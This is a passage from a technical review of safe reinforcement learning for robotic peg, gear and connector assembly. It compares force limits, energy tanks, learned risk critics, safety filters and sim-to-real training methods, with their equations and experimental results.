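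CAP reads the controller's exact stiffness, damping, smoothing and dead zone at every step. The simulator changes these values between trials and also redraws the dead zone every two seconds, on a schedule available to the filter. When Bagci and colleagues gave the filter fixed nominal values instead, the safe success rate under the 5 N limit fell from 97.6% to 32.4% for the peg and from 93.1% to 15.2% for the gear. Violations also returned, in 155 of 1,920 peg trials and 418 of 1,920 gear trials.

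The dead zone is the hardest of these values to obtain on a real arm. Stiffness and smoothing are set in the control software, but the dead zone comes from friction and other losses that someone would have to measure. Ignoring it is safe but makes the robot too weak. When the filter counted the whole command as applied force, the force never exceeded the limit, but success on the peg task fell to 11.1%. The simulated dead zones range up to 5 N, and the filter allowed at most 2.43 N along each axis, so for about half of the sampled dead zones the arm could not push along that axis at all.

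Bagci and colleagues also trained one planner with a filter that used only an estimate of the dead zone, accurate to within 0.25 N, and did not use the redraw schedule. The planner and filter together kept the force under 5 N in all 640 peg trials and completed 39.5% of them. This filter still used exact values for the other controller settings.

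## What protection do compliant controllers and learned risk estimates give?

CAP was reliable only when it had the controller's exact settings, and the other filters needed a model of the contact or of the robot's motion. Compliant controllers and learned risk estimates offer protection without a predictive model of the task. Compliant controllers limit how hard the arm pushes, whatever action the policy outputs. Learned risk estimates rate an action by what happened after similar earlier actions. Both can run alongside a model-based supervisor.

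### Why softness is not enough

Compliance usually comes from impedance control with a low stiffness. The contact force also depends on how far inside a surface the policy places the target, so low stiffness alone does not limit it. At a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, a target 1 cm inside the surface gives 3 N and a target 10 cm inside gives 30 N. *SHaRe-RL* raises this objection to methods in which the policy learns to adjust the stiffness.

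In He and Deng's simulated insertions, the policy outputs a controller gain, which sets the stiffness, and the controller clips it to a range chosen for the task. Clipping keeps the gain in that range but doesn't guarantee that the force stays under its limit. When they ran the controller at fixed gains, moving from the lowest gain to the highest raised the 95th percentile of peak force by 1.3 N but hardly changed the median, so stiffness mattered mostly in the hardest contacts.

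### A force limit that tightens on contact

*SHaRe-RL* limits the commanded force directly, with a separate limit for each axis:

$$F_{lim} = \alpha(|F|)\,F_{max}, \qquad \alpha(F) = \alpha_{min} + (1-\alpha_{min})\,e^{-F/\theta},$$

where $F$ is the measured force, $\alpha_{min}$ sets the lowest the limit can go, and $\theta$ sets how quickly it falls. In free space the arm may use up to 30 N to move itself about. Once it touches something, the limit shrinks and settles at 5 N. The equivalent limits for torque are 10 and 0.5 newton-metres.

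The proof that the force settles assumes a rigid contact, in which each measured force equals the previous command, and a policy that always pushes as hard as the limit allows. The force then follows $F_{t+1} = \alpha(F_t)F_{max}$. It settles at 5 N if a small rise in force near 5 N lowers the limit by less than that rise.

For example, with $\alpha_{min} = 0.15$ and $\theta$ chosen to match, the force starts at 0 N, then goes to 30, 4.5, 5.2 and 4.9 N, and soon settles at 5 N. With $\alpha_{min} = 0$, it would keep oscillating between almost 0 and almost 30 N.

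Even in the well-behaved case, the first contact force in this model is 30 N, because the limit can't shrink until the sensor has registered the contact. The proof covers the final force but not the initial peak. In a hardware test, a UR3e arm was commanded to push with 20 N against a rigid stop. Over 20 attempts, the force took 0.3 seconds on average to settle within 1 N of the 5 N target. That is about ten times as long as the brief collisions described earlier, so this limit mainly controls the pushing force after the initial impact.

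The assembly task was to insert industrial connectors that snap into place, with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. Scripted movements handled the approach and the rough alignment. The policy took over for the fine insertion, where it controlled two sideways speeds and the rotation about the connector's axis. The script still provided some of the protection, because most of the contact force acted along the direction of insertion, where the policy could not push harder.

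A human operator provided more protection. The operator recorded 20 demonstrations before training and could hold down a button during training to replace the policy's action. The operator intervened often at first but had stopped by the end of the three hours.

| Version | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 3.5 s |
| No corrections during training | 45% | 7.5 s |
| No corrections or demonstrations | 35% | 7.9 s |
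| Corrections and demonstrations, no scripted steps | 65% | 7.4 s |
| Human expert | 100% | 4.5 s |

These figures come from two training runs per method and 20 test trials at the end of training. They don't include contact forces or a count of hard contacts during training, so they can't show how much damage the force limits prevented. The adaptive limit was compared with another kind of limit only when human operators recorded demonstrations. The operators completed every demonstration with the adaptive limit, in 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 90% in 5.2 seconds when the limit stayed the same in free space and in contact.

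Demonstrations can also restrict exploration directly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Padalkar (2026) had the robot explore more where human demonstrations differed and less where they agreed, and set hard limits on the robot's state. A real arm learned to join a BNC connector, a small plug for coaxial cable, in 45 trials on average and reduced the contact force. A motion learned only from the demonstrations had failed because it didn't account for contact or for small errors in the arm's position.

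### Stopping after a collision

Most industrial arms accept only position commands, and they treat contact as a disturbance to overcome. Beltran-Hernandez (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Assembly Tasks*, a doctoral thesis, added a force controller to such an arm and let the policy choose both the motion and the controller's settings. The thesis also uses a fail-safe mechanism, which Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) first described in *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*. It makes three checks:

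1. If no set of joint angles reaches the commanded position, the arm stays where it is.
2. If a joint would have to turn faster than its speed limit, the arm also stays where it is.
3. If the contact force exceeds the force limit, the trial ends.

The checks on joint angles and speed happen before the arm moves, but they ignore contact. The force check triggers only after the force has exceeded the limit. The published algorithm reads the force once per policy step, or every 50 milliseconds, so a 25-millisecond collision could begin and end between readings.

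On real hardware, the arm learned to fit a metal ring over a bolt with 0.2 mm of clearance, and a peg into a pulley with 0.05 mm. Each training session had at least 100 trials. For the ring, the force exceeded the limit 45 times per session with one type of force controller and 34 times with the other. For the peg, the counts were 26 and 4, partly because the pulley was slightly flexible. The fail-safe did not prevent collisions, but it stopped the arm from continuing to press after one and let training carry on. An ordinary emergency stop would have required a person to restart the robot.

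Penalising violations in the reward reduced their number. In simulated peg insertion, the best version of one controller averaged 121 collisions per session with the penalty and 206 without it, a 41% reduction. (The thesis lists it as 70% because it divides by the smaller number.) After training on the real peg, the policy softened the arm at first contact, then stiffened it once the peg was aligned.

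A force sensor at the wrist can't reliably detect a collision at the robot's elbow. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (Zhu, Kang and Chen, 2022) describes an estimator that detects such collisions by comparing the arm's momentum with the momentum its motors should have produced. If the unexplained torque exceeds 1.5 newton-metres, the controller stops the arm from pushing in the direction of the contact while the tool continues its task. The method requires an accurate model of the arm's own mass and at least one spare joint, but no model of the surroundings.

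In their experiment, a real arm wiping a whiteboard swerved into an object that a person held in its path. The contact force was about a third of that from a controller that was compliant only at the tool. Again, the protection comes only after the first blow. Zhu and colleagues kept the estimator's gain low, at 1.5, to avoid jitter. If that gain is per second, the estimate takes about 0.11 seconds to reach the threshold under a steady load of 10 newton-metres, and a blow of the same size lasting 25 milliseconds would raise it to only 0.4 newton-metres, too little to be detected.

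### Energy budgets

Some controllers limit energy instead of force. They use an energy tank, which tracks how much more energy the controller may use to move the arm. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) combines a tank with movement primitives, which build a smooth path by adding up a few bump-shaped curves. The policy adjusts the size of each curve instead of choosing each small movement.

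A hundred times a second, the tank multiplies the command by

$$\gamma = \min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{P_{max}}{p},\ \frac{E}{p\,\Delta t}\Big),$$

where $p$ is the power the command would deliver, $P_{max}$ the power limit, $E$ the energy left and $\Delta t$ the time step. It then subtracts the energy spent. In the published equations the tank never refills, so one budget has to last for the whole trial, and an empty tank reduces every command to zero.

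The weakness of a power limit in assembly is that it allows more force at lower speeds, because power is force times speed. With an illustrative limit of 1 watt, an arm moving at 50 mm per second may push with 20 N, and an arm moving at 5 mm per second may push with 200 N. An arm that has stopped against a wedged peg delivers no power, so the tank doesn't limit its force, and another limit is needed, such as a cap on the distance to the target.

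Huang and colleagues tested the method on pushing boxes and on sliding a tool through a maze by touch. In the real maze, the robot succeeded in 89% of trials with movement primitives and in 60% with a policy that chose each small movement. The 95th percentile of the force at the wrist was 8.5 N with primitives and 11.2 N without them. Both versions had the same energy budget, so these differences come from the primitives' smoother paths, not the energy tank.

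The power still exceeded its limit 2.3% of the time with movement primitives, probably because the tank scales the commanded force, whereas the measured force also includes impacts. A simulated box-pushing test compared versions with and without the tank, but the tank's own contribution is hard to judge because the paper's table and text are inconsistent about whether one of the versions without it used movement primitives.

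### A critic that predicts violations

A learned risk estimate can stop an action before the force exceeds its limit. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the chance of a future violation. If the estimate is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over and tries to reduce the risk. Neither the critic nor the recovery policy needs a model of how the robot or the parts move.

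Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024), in *SRL-VIC*, applied this to contact force. Their safety critic learns

$$Q_{risk}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{risk}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{risk}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the force in state $s_t$ exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $\gamma_{risk}$ gives less weight to violations further in the future. The robot carries out the policy's action if $Q_{risk}$ is at most a threshold $\varepsilon_{risk}$, and the recovery policy's action if it is higher.

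The published settings make the critic short-sighted. According to the equation, with $\gamma_{risk} = 0.65$, an action certain to cause a violation at the next step scores 0.65, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so even a perfectly accurate critic would never trigger the recovery policy in time. The software may count a violation at the step that causes it, which would raise that score to 1, but a violation one step later would still score only 0.65. A later version of the method uses $\gamma_{risk} = 0.85$ and a threshold of 0.65, so an accurate critic would flag a certain violation two steps ahead.

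The task was a maze rather than an assembly: a simulated arm without vision had to push a 30 mm peg along a 50 mm channel and shove heavy balls aside. The policy chose steps of up to 3 cm along each axis and a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. With both at their maximum, the arm presses with 30 N when a step along one axis is blocked.

Before training the task policy, Zhang and colleagues ran a script that placed the arm near one of six points in the maze and moved it in a random direction. Of the 40,018 recorded moves, 185 involved a violation. The safety critic and the recovery policy trained on these data first, then continued to learn alongside the task policy.

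Both networks received only force and torque readings, to keep them from memorising the wall positions. This helped them work in mazes of other shapes, but it also meant they couldn't detect a wall before contact. In free space, the critic's risk estimate can depend only on the action's size and stiffness. The estimate becomes more informative once the peg is touching something and the force has begun to rise.

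Zhang and colleagues compared the full method with one version that had no recovery policy and two that had a fixed stiffness, training each three times for 1,500 trials:

- The full method had the most successes, and fewer violations than every version except the one fixed at 300 newtons per metre.
- That softest version had the fewest violations, but it got stuck at the balls.
- The version without a recovery policy came second overall, ahead of both versions with a recovery policy and fixed stiffness.

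Being able to change the stiffness therefore seems to have mattered more than the risk estimate for completing the task. The trained policy completed all 100 simulated trials without a violation. On a real arm, it succeeded in four of five trials at first, and in six of six after retraining with noise added to its readings. The channel left 20 mm of clearance around the peg, 40 times as much as in the peg experiment by Noseworthy and colleagues.

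### Where the examples of violations come from

A risk critic can't learn to recognize violations without examples of them. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot exploring to find its limits has to exceed them many times. If the maze data had come from real connectors, its 185 violations would have been 185 contacts above the force limit before the learner started on the task.

They collect the examples beforehand, under human supervision or from earlier tasks. SRL-VIC collects them with a script in simulation, where collisions cause no damage. Scripting a collision is also much easier than demonstrating a whole task. The examples need not be destructive on real hardware either. If a connector can withstand 30 N, a script could collect violations of a 10 N limit, preferably on a spare part.

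This answers the objection only if the script produces the kinds of failure that occur in the task. A single random move will soon hit a wall, but it is unlikely to reproduce a peg that tilts slightly, catches and wedges over several steps. A script for assembly would have to include deliberate misalignments. Simulating the resulting forces even roughly right is difficult, for the reasons given earlier. Even with the examples, the arm in the maze still exceeded the force limit while pushing the balls early in training.

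### Learned caution and enforced limits

Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, combined the safety critic with an energy tank in a similar maze, with a force limit of 40 N. They ended a training trial whenever the arm broke a force or energy limit, so the critic learned from both kinds of violation. In 300 simulated tests, policies trained with a budget of 4 joules exceeded it 26 times. With a filter that enforced the energy limits, no policy exceeded them. Training with an energy budget was still useful, because those policies used less energy than policies trained without one when both had the same filter.

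The filter gave no protection during training. It was turned off because it would have corrected unsafe actions before the policy could learn from their effects. It also did not guarantee safe forces after training, when one of the policies still exceeded the force limit twice with the filter on. Increasing the arm's stiffness draws energy from this method's tank only while the arm is moving.

The table compares these methods with CAP, the model-based filter from the previous section.

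| Protection | What it needs beforehand | When it acts on force | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive limit, *SHaRe-RL* | Force limits for each axis | After the sensor registers contact | The push settles at the limit if the contact is rigid |
| Fail-safe, Beltran-Hernandez | Robot geometry, speed and force limits | After a violation | The trial ends once the sensor registers a violation |
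| Energy tank, Huang and colleagues | Power and energy limits | While the arm is moving | Commanded power stays within its limit |
| Risk critic, SRL-VIC | Examples of violations | Before an action, mostly once contact has begun | Nothing |
| CAP | Exact controller settings, impact measurements, distance to the surface | Before contact and during it | The controller's predicted push stays within the limit if an acceptable action exists |

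Only CAP slows the arm as the part approaches a surface, and its results suggested that approach speed accounted for most of the remaining violations. A fixed speed limit like Beltran-Hernandez's can also reduce the force of first contact, but it slows the arm everywhere. CAP's advantage depends on knowing where the surface is. If a part has shifted in its fixture, the arm may arrive too fast, though a compliant controller can still limit the force after contact.

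In their survey, Zhang and colleagues recommend combining energy-limiting compliant control with an explicit force envelope, and note that both work with filters that account for uncertainty. In such a combination, a risk critic could detect patterns that are hard to model, such as the force buildup before a peg wedges. The critic would still need a separate force limit as a backup, because even a perfectly accurate critic allows any action whose risk is below the threshold.

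## Is a supervisor still needed if the robot learns in simulation?

The strongest argument against letting an untrained robot explore on real hardware, even with a supervisor, is that simulated crashes cause no damage. If a policy can learn entirely in simulation and then assemble real parts without further training, the supervisor has no dangerous exploration left to prevent.

The case for simulation is stronger because learning takes so many attempts, at least 26,000 for He and Deng's insertion policy. Simulation also makes learning easier because the critic can use the exact positions of the parts during training, which a real robot can only estimate. The simulator can also change the friction, stiffness and sensor noise from trial to trial. This domain randomisation keeps the policy from relying on one set of values that may not match the real robot's.

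### From simulation straight to real parts

The best evidence for this approach is *InsertAnything*, from September 2026. Its policies were trained only in simulation, on pegs with five different cross-sections. Their inputs were the gripper's position relative to the hole, the gripper's speed and the force at the fingertips.

Much of the work went into the reward. An earlier kind of reward measured the distance between the peg and its final position. A policy that couldn't get the peg into a tight hole learned to put it down beside the block containing the hole, where it was at nearly the right height. The new reward pays for downward progress only to the extent that the peg is lined up:

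$$r = w_{xy}r_{xy} + w_R r_R + w_z\, e^{-\kappa d_{xy}}\,\mathbb{I}[d_R < \epsilon_R]\; r_z .$$

Here $r_{xy}$, $r_R$ and $r_z$ reward sideways alignment, rotation and depth, and the $w$ terms are their weights. With the published $\kappa$ of 100 per metre, the policy receives 37% of the depth reward when the peg is 10 mm to the side and 90% when it is 1 mm to the side. The depth reward is zero if the rotation error $d_R$ is above the threshold $\epsilon_R$, which was 1 degree for the hexagonal peg. The full reward adds bonuses for progress and small penalties for large or abrupt actions, but has no term for contact force.

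The team tested the policies on ManipulationNet, a benchmark that sends the same physical parts to every participant. Its peg test has 20 tasks, covering five hole shapes at four clearances from 3 mm down to 0.02 mm. The robot completed all 20, the first perfect score under a protocol in which a person reports progress but doesn't control the insertion. It used one policy per shape, each trained only at 0.1 mm of clearance. One run of 20 tasks is a small sample, and a robot with a true success rate of 86% would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. In the team's own tests at 0.02 mm, with separately trained policies, the robot succeeded in 75 of 80 trials, compared with 45 of 80 for policies without force readings.

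One policy, trained only on a hexagonal peg, also succeeded in 152 of 160 trials (95%) across eight real tasks it had never practised. The parts included a USB connector, mains plugs, a gear and three connectors from electric-vehicle batteries. Before each task, someone guided the arm by hand to the fully inserted position and recorded it, so the policy had to correct small errors but not find the socket from scratch.

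Contact forces were also low. In 45 trials with errors of up to 3 mm in the hole's recorded position, the peak force averaged 2.65 N for the policy with force readings and 3.08 N for the one without. The controller probably helped keep these forces low. On the real arm, the policy could place its target at most 10 mm from the gripper along each axis, half the distance allowed in simulation. At a stiffness of 300 N/m, the top of the usual training range, this limits the steady push to 3 N per axis. The arm's workspace was also limited. Simulation removed the need for dangerous exploration, but the finished policy still relied on a compliant controller and hand-set limits.

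### Training a policy to respect a force limit

The *InsertAnything* policies have no setting for how hard they may press. In FORGE, Noseworthy and colleagues made the force threshold one of the policy's inputs. For every simulated trial, the training program draws a threshold between 5 and 10 N, gives it to the policy and uses the same number in the penalty for excess force described earlier. The policy therefore learns behaviors ranging from cautious to firm, and an operator can choose among them without retraining.

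The penalty uses the simulator's exact force, while the policy receives a noisy reading. For the peg, one step at 5 N over the threshold subtracts 1 point, which equals the bonus for finishing. For the gear and the nut, the same excess subtracts a quarter of a point.

The training program also varies the controller's stiffness without giving the policy its value. A stiffer controller turns the same action into a harder push, so the policy has to use the force readings to determine how large an action it can take without pushing too hard. This also worked on a real arm, where the policy with force readings kept the average force low across five stiffness settings. For a policy without them, the average force often exceeded the 7.5 N threshold at the stiffer settings.

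An adjustable force threshold is useful when nobody knows how much force a part needs. Noseworthy and colleagues tested this on a real snap-fit buckle that took 15 N to close. The robot started with a threshold of 7.5 N and added 5 N after each attempt that it judged a failure. The buckle closed in all ten runs, nine times on the third attempt, when the threshold was 17.5 N. In the other run it closed when the threshold was 12.5 N, so the policy probably exceeded the threshold.

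The threshold is therefore a soft limit. In the real peg trials, the average peak force was 12.8 N, although no threshold used in training was above 10 N. Training with the penalty still seems to have helped, because a version trained without it peaked at 16.6 N with the same controller stiffness. That version also succeeded less often (71% against 84%), but with 45 trials each, this difference could be due to chance. Softening the controller without the penalty reduced the peak to 11.9 N, but success fell to 64%. A penalty discourages hard contacts without ruling them out, which is also why the FORGE policy almost never stayed within 5 N in the simulated tests by Bagci and colleagues.

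### Letting the policy choose between position and force

Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026), in *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, changed the commands available to a policy that inserts a fragile peg. With position control, the policy chooses where the gripper should go, and the contact force is whatever results. With hybrid position-force control, it chooses for each direction whether to command a position or a force:

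$$u = \begin{cases} k_p(x_d - x) - k_d v & \text{position}\\ k_f(f_d - f) & \text{force,}\end{cases}$$

where $x_d$ and $f_d$ are the position and force that the policy asks for, and $x$, $v$ and $f$ are the measured position, speed and force. The controller can then press the peg down with a steady force while moving it sideways to look for the hole.

When to use force control is hard to learn by trial and error. If the policy chooses force control in empty space, nothing pushes back and the arm keeps accelerating. Early in training the arm is rarely in contact with anything, so choosing force control usually has this result, and the policy soon stops choosing it.

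The MATCH method changes training in two ways. It updates only the command that the controller used, so a force command that had no effect is neither reinforced nor discouraged. It also uses the simulator's record of which directions are in contact to train the policy to choose force control in those directions and position control in the others. These contact labels are a kind of model-based advice, like the suggestions from a trajectory optimiser, but they cover only the type of control, not the movement.

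The table gives results for simulated pegs with a 10 N limit, averaged over five training runs of 100 test trials each.

| Version | Success | Trials over 10 N | Average force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position control | 95.4% | 1.6% | 1.9 N |
| Position control with adjustable stiffness | 95.2% | 1.4% | 2.0 N |
| Hybrid control with contact labels only | 98.2% | 0.4% | 3.0 N |
| MATCH | 97.0% | 0.0% | 2.7 N |
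| MATCH without contact labels | 82.0% | 8.2% | 1.7 N |

Brown and colleagues call a trial over the limit a "break", although the simulated peg stays intact and the trial ends. MATCH had no breaks in 500 trials, but the break rate for position control varied so much between training runs (its standard error was 1.5 percentage points) that the difference may come from one or two poor runs. The contact labels had a clearer effect. Without them, the policy chose force control less than 0.1% of the time during training and had the highest break rate in the table.

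MATCH also pressed harder on average than position control but broke fewer pegs. Position-control policies tended to bounce off the surface as they searched, while the hybrid policies pushed steadily, which raises the average force but avoids repeated impacts.

The team then ran 1,600 insertions on a real Franka arm without further training. With errors of up to 7.5 mm in the hole's estimated position, MATCH succeeded in 68% of trials and position control in 33%. MATCH succeeded about as often as the version with adjustable stiffness, and its average force was up to 30% lower.

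Only one real trial counted as a break, and it involved position control. One break is too few to rank the methods. The force limit on the real arm was 20 N, twice the limit in simulation, and short impacts could have gone uncounted. The arm estimated force from its joint torques a thousand times a second and smoothed the estimates by giving each new one a weight of 8%. After five readings of a constant force, the smoothed value rises from zero to only $1 - 0.92^5$, or 34%, of that force, so a 5-millisecond impact would need to reach about 59 N for the smoothed value to hit 20 N.

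### How far simulated contact is from real contact

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, measured the difference between simulated and real contact forces. They had a robot finger tap a flat surface three times, then repeated the same commands in MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, with the same starting position and controller settings. The simulated and real forces differed by 5.3 N (root mean square), more than the 5 N limit in some of the insertion experiments. They tested only one finger and one sequence of taps, so the difference may not be the same for a peg in a gripper.

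They also used a spring formula, stiffness times position error, to estimate the force on each finger for contacts of up to 20 N. With the stiffness fitted to real data, the estimates were off by 3.5 N on average over ten fingers. A small network trained on real force readings to correct the formula reduced the error to 0.25 N. That figure is probably too low, because neighbouring moments from the same recording could appear in both the training and the test data. A supervisor that relies on the spring formula alone could be wrong by several newtons, even with the stiffness fitted to real data.

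Some of the gap between simulation and the real robot comes from controller settings rather than physics. Noseworthy and colleagues point out that policies from IndustReal, an earlier assembly system, were trained with a soft simulated controller that applied at most 3 N, while the controller on the real robot was stiff enough to apply 15 N or more. The policies received no force readings, so they couldn't compensate.

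The shapes of simulated parts can be wrong too. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) tested three common ways of representing a hole in MuJoCo by dropping a perfectly centred peg into each. With the default settings, the peg jammed or stopped on the rim every time because the simulated shapes were slightly inaccurate. A policy trained on such a hole would learn to deal with obstructions that don't exist. They then wrote a program that builds holes from exact pieces, and the peg fell straight in.

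Their own policy, which senses contact only through the arm's joint movements, was nearly perfect in simulation but succeeded in 173 of 237 real trials (73%). The clearances were 0.5 to 1.5 mm, far looser than the tightest in *InsertAnything*, but this policy had no force sensor and wasn't given the hole's location.

In *Play2Perfect*, Lum, Kedia and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop with a five-fingered hand. Their policy trained entirely in simulation, first moving simple objects into random positions and then learning each assembly task. It inserted a T-shaped peg in 92% of simulated trials at 1 mm of clearance and 80% at 0.2 mm. On the real robot, it succeeded in 10 of 10 trials at 10 mm, 9 of 10 at 2 mm and 6 of 10 at 0.5 mm. Problems other than contact may also have contributed. Of 18 failures across all their real tasks, four happened because the camera system lost track of the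 object and eight because the hand dropped it.

High success in simulation can also hide problems that appear on the real robot. *Zero-shot Sim2Real Transfer for Magnet-Based Tactile Sensor on Insertion Tasks* (2025) describes three techniques for closing the gap between simulated and real touch readings. Leaving out any of them still gave more than 80% success in simulation, but the real robot needed all three.

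### What real parts can still teach

Some parts have no good model to train on. Hansen and colleagues limited their experiments to 100 pairs of parts because preparing each one for simulation is still slow manual work. The simulator that Noseworthy and colleagues used treats parts as rigid, so they used springs to imitate the buckle's bending clips. In another test, their robot fitted a large gear in only three of five attempts. It had trained with one neighbouring gear, and the real gearbox had three.

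Parts also change as they wear. Noseworthy and colleagues note that the force needed to close a snap-fit connector can shift as the connector wears. A fixed policy can respond to force readings within a trial, but it can't learn from a week of failed insertions. Learning on the real robot avoids the gap between simulation and reality, because the training data come from the arm and parts used in the actual task.

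A robot can combine simulation with real practice. Levy and colleagues' planner trained in simulation and then used only 15 to 30 minutes of real data. A robot that starts real practice with a competent policy makes far fewer risky attempts, but it still makes some.

Fine-tuning by trial and error also requires adding back some of the random variation in actions that a finished policy no longer needs. On the real arm, the *InsertAnything* policies always carried out their average action, with no random variation. Brown and colleagues had to cut the random variation of two of their policies to 5% of its trained size before those policies performed well on the real arm.

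Suppose the variation moves the target up or down by a standard deviation of 3 mm, and the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre. About one action in 44 would then add more than 6 N to the downward push if the arm had time to respond fully. At 15 actions a second, that is three or four times in a ten-second trial. Smoothing the actions would reduce the extra force, but a fragile connector would still need a limit that holds whatever action the policy draws. A safety filter or a force-limiting controller like the one in *SHaRe-RL* is most useful in this case.

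In simulation, a supervisor has no real parts to protect, but it can still change what the policy learns. In MATCH, the policy learned from contact labels when to control force, and removing the labels led to far more breaks. Similarly, planners trained with Bagci and colleagues' filter completed far more assemblies than planners given the filter only after training. If a real robot will run with a filter, its policy should therefore train with that filter in simulation. For a task with no strict force limit, the *InsertAnything* results suggest that a compliant controller and a good reward can be enough.

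## How much does limiting force cost in learning speed and task success?

A force limit can slow learning, lower the finished policy's success rate, or make each assembly take longer. These effects need separate measurements, because a policy may be just as reliable with the limit but need twice the training or take twice as long for each assembly.

Limiting force can reduce task success because the limit rules out some ways of doing the task, and the supervisor that enforces it may also rule out others that would have been safe.

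### A filter need not lower the best safe result

Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a good enough filter rules out nothing useful. They start with a set of failure states that the robot must never enter, which in assembly could be all states where the contact force exceeds its limit. From some other states, failure is unavoidable, for example when the force is still low but the arm is moving too fast to stop before it hits the part. Removing both kinds of state leaves the largest set from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the robot inside this set.

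A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. With such a filter, the highest expected total reward from state $s$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\big\{\, r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \,\big\},$$

where $a$ is the proposed action, $\phi(s,a)$ the action that leaves the filter and $s'$ the next state. The learner may propose anything, but only safe actions come out, and every safe action is available because the filter doesn't change it. The maximum is therefore the same as if the learner had chosen among safe actions from the start. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best filtered policy earns exactly as much as the best safe policy. A policy that falls slightly short of the best in the filtered problem falls short of the best safe policy by no more than that.

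Suppose a robot can push with 0 to 10 N, the force limit is 5 N and a latch closes at 4 N. A filter that caps pushes at 5 N still lets the robot close the latch. A filter that caps them at 3 N also protects the part, but the latch never closes. If the latch needs 7 N, every safe policy fails, whichever filter is used. The proof guarantees the best result possible within the force limit, which may be much worse than the best result without one.

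The result requires every training trial to start in the safe set, the rewards to be bounded, and the dynamics, rewards and filter to stay the same over time. The learning algorithm must explore enough under the filter to converge, and the same filter must stay on after training. Even then, the result describes only the eventual outcome of learning, not how long it takes.

A perfect filter is the hardest condition to meet in assembly because it would have to predict which pushes lead to excessive force. That depends on friction and the exact position of the hole, which the robot usually can't measure. A practical filter leaves room for error and so blocks some safe actions. Under a 5 N limit, for example, CAP allows a straight downward push of at most 2.43 N. Connector wear also breaks the assumption that the dynamics stay the same.

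### How often would the supervisor interrupt a good policy?

For imperfect supervisors, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, put a bound on the loss. Their method, SAILR, needs a backup policy $\mu$, such as braking. It also needs an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the risk of eventual failure if the robot takes action $a$ and then follows the backup. The backup takes over when

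$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

meaning that the proposed action is riskier than the backup's own action by more than a threshold $\eta$.

SAILR's rule differs from Recovery RL's fixed risk threshold when the robot is already in a state where even the backup will probably fail. A fixed threshold rejects almost every action there and hands control to the backup anyway. SAILR's rule stops intervening and lets the learner try something else.

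From the learner's point of view, an intervention ends the trial with a reward of −1. The learner therefore tries to avoid interventions, and the finished policy is meant to run without the supervisor. If $\pi^*$ is any policy chosen for comparison and $\hat\pi$ the learned one, Wagener and colleagues prove that

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon .$$

Here $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ triggers an intervention during a trial, with later interventions counting for less. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how much worse the learner performs than the best policy in the version of the task with interventions.

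Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $P$ is 5%, the first term allows a loss of up to 10% of the largest possible total. An intermediate result in the same paper gives a tighter factor, $1 + 1/(1-\gamma)$, which roughly halves the allowed loss when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

The two theories agree on the cases they both cover. A perfect filter never interrupts the best safe policy, so $P$ is zero for that policy. In assembly, $P$ depends on how the supervisor treats ordinary contact. A robot that finds a hole by touch has to touch the rim in most trials, so a backup that retracts at the first touch would interrupt nearly every good insertion, and the bound would guarantee very little. A backup that retracts only at 15 N would rarely interrupt a policy whose force usually peaks at 7 N.

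Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot and a simulated running robot that had to keep one of its links within a range of heights. SAILR led to far fewer violations during training than methods that treat safety as a constraint on average cost, and the running robot performed about as well as it did with one of those methods. A simpler rule, based on the link's predicted height, prevented all violations during training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe once it was removed. This is probably because the rule rejected every action in some states, so the learner could not find an acceptable one.

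### Faster learning from fewer mistakes

A filter can speed up learning by keeping the robot in states where practice is useful. Oh and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to drive to a goal among pillars in one task and follow a circle inside a walled square in the other. The filter worked like model predictive shielding, with a learned backup policy that had to bring the car to a safe stop. The car never broke a safety limit in five training runs of each task, and its final reward matched or exceeded an unfiltered learner's.

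In the circle task, where the reward for speed favored risky driving near the walls, the filtered learner also improved much faster. It had little advantage in the other task, because the car could often reach the goal without going near an obstacle.

These comparisons leave out the training needed to make the filter. The backup policy took 2 million steps to train, while the two tasks took 100,000 and 150,000. The car can reuse the filter for other tasks if its dynamics and safety limits stay the same. An assembly robot would benefit less from reuse, because a new connector changes the contact dynamics and often the force limit.

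Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the costs in more detail with a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. Their filter plans a short way ahead and changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping a safe path available. They made three changes to ordinary training:

- The filter checks every action during training.
- The reward falls by $\alpha\lVert u_{proposed}-u_{executed}\rVert^2$, so large corrections cost more.
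- Each trial starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe path.

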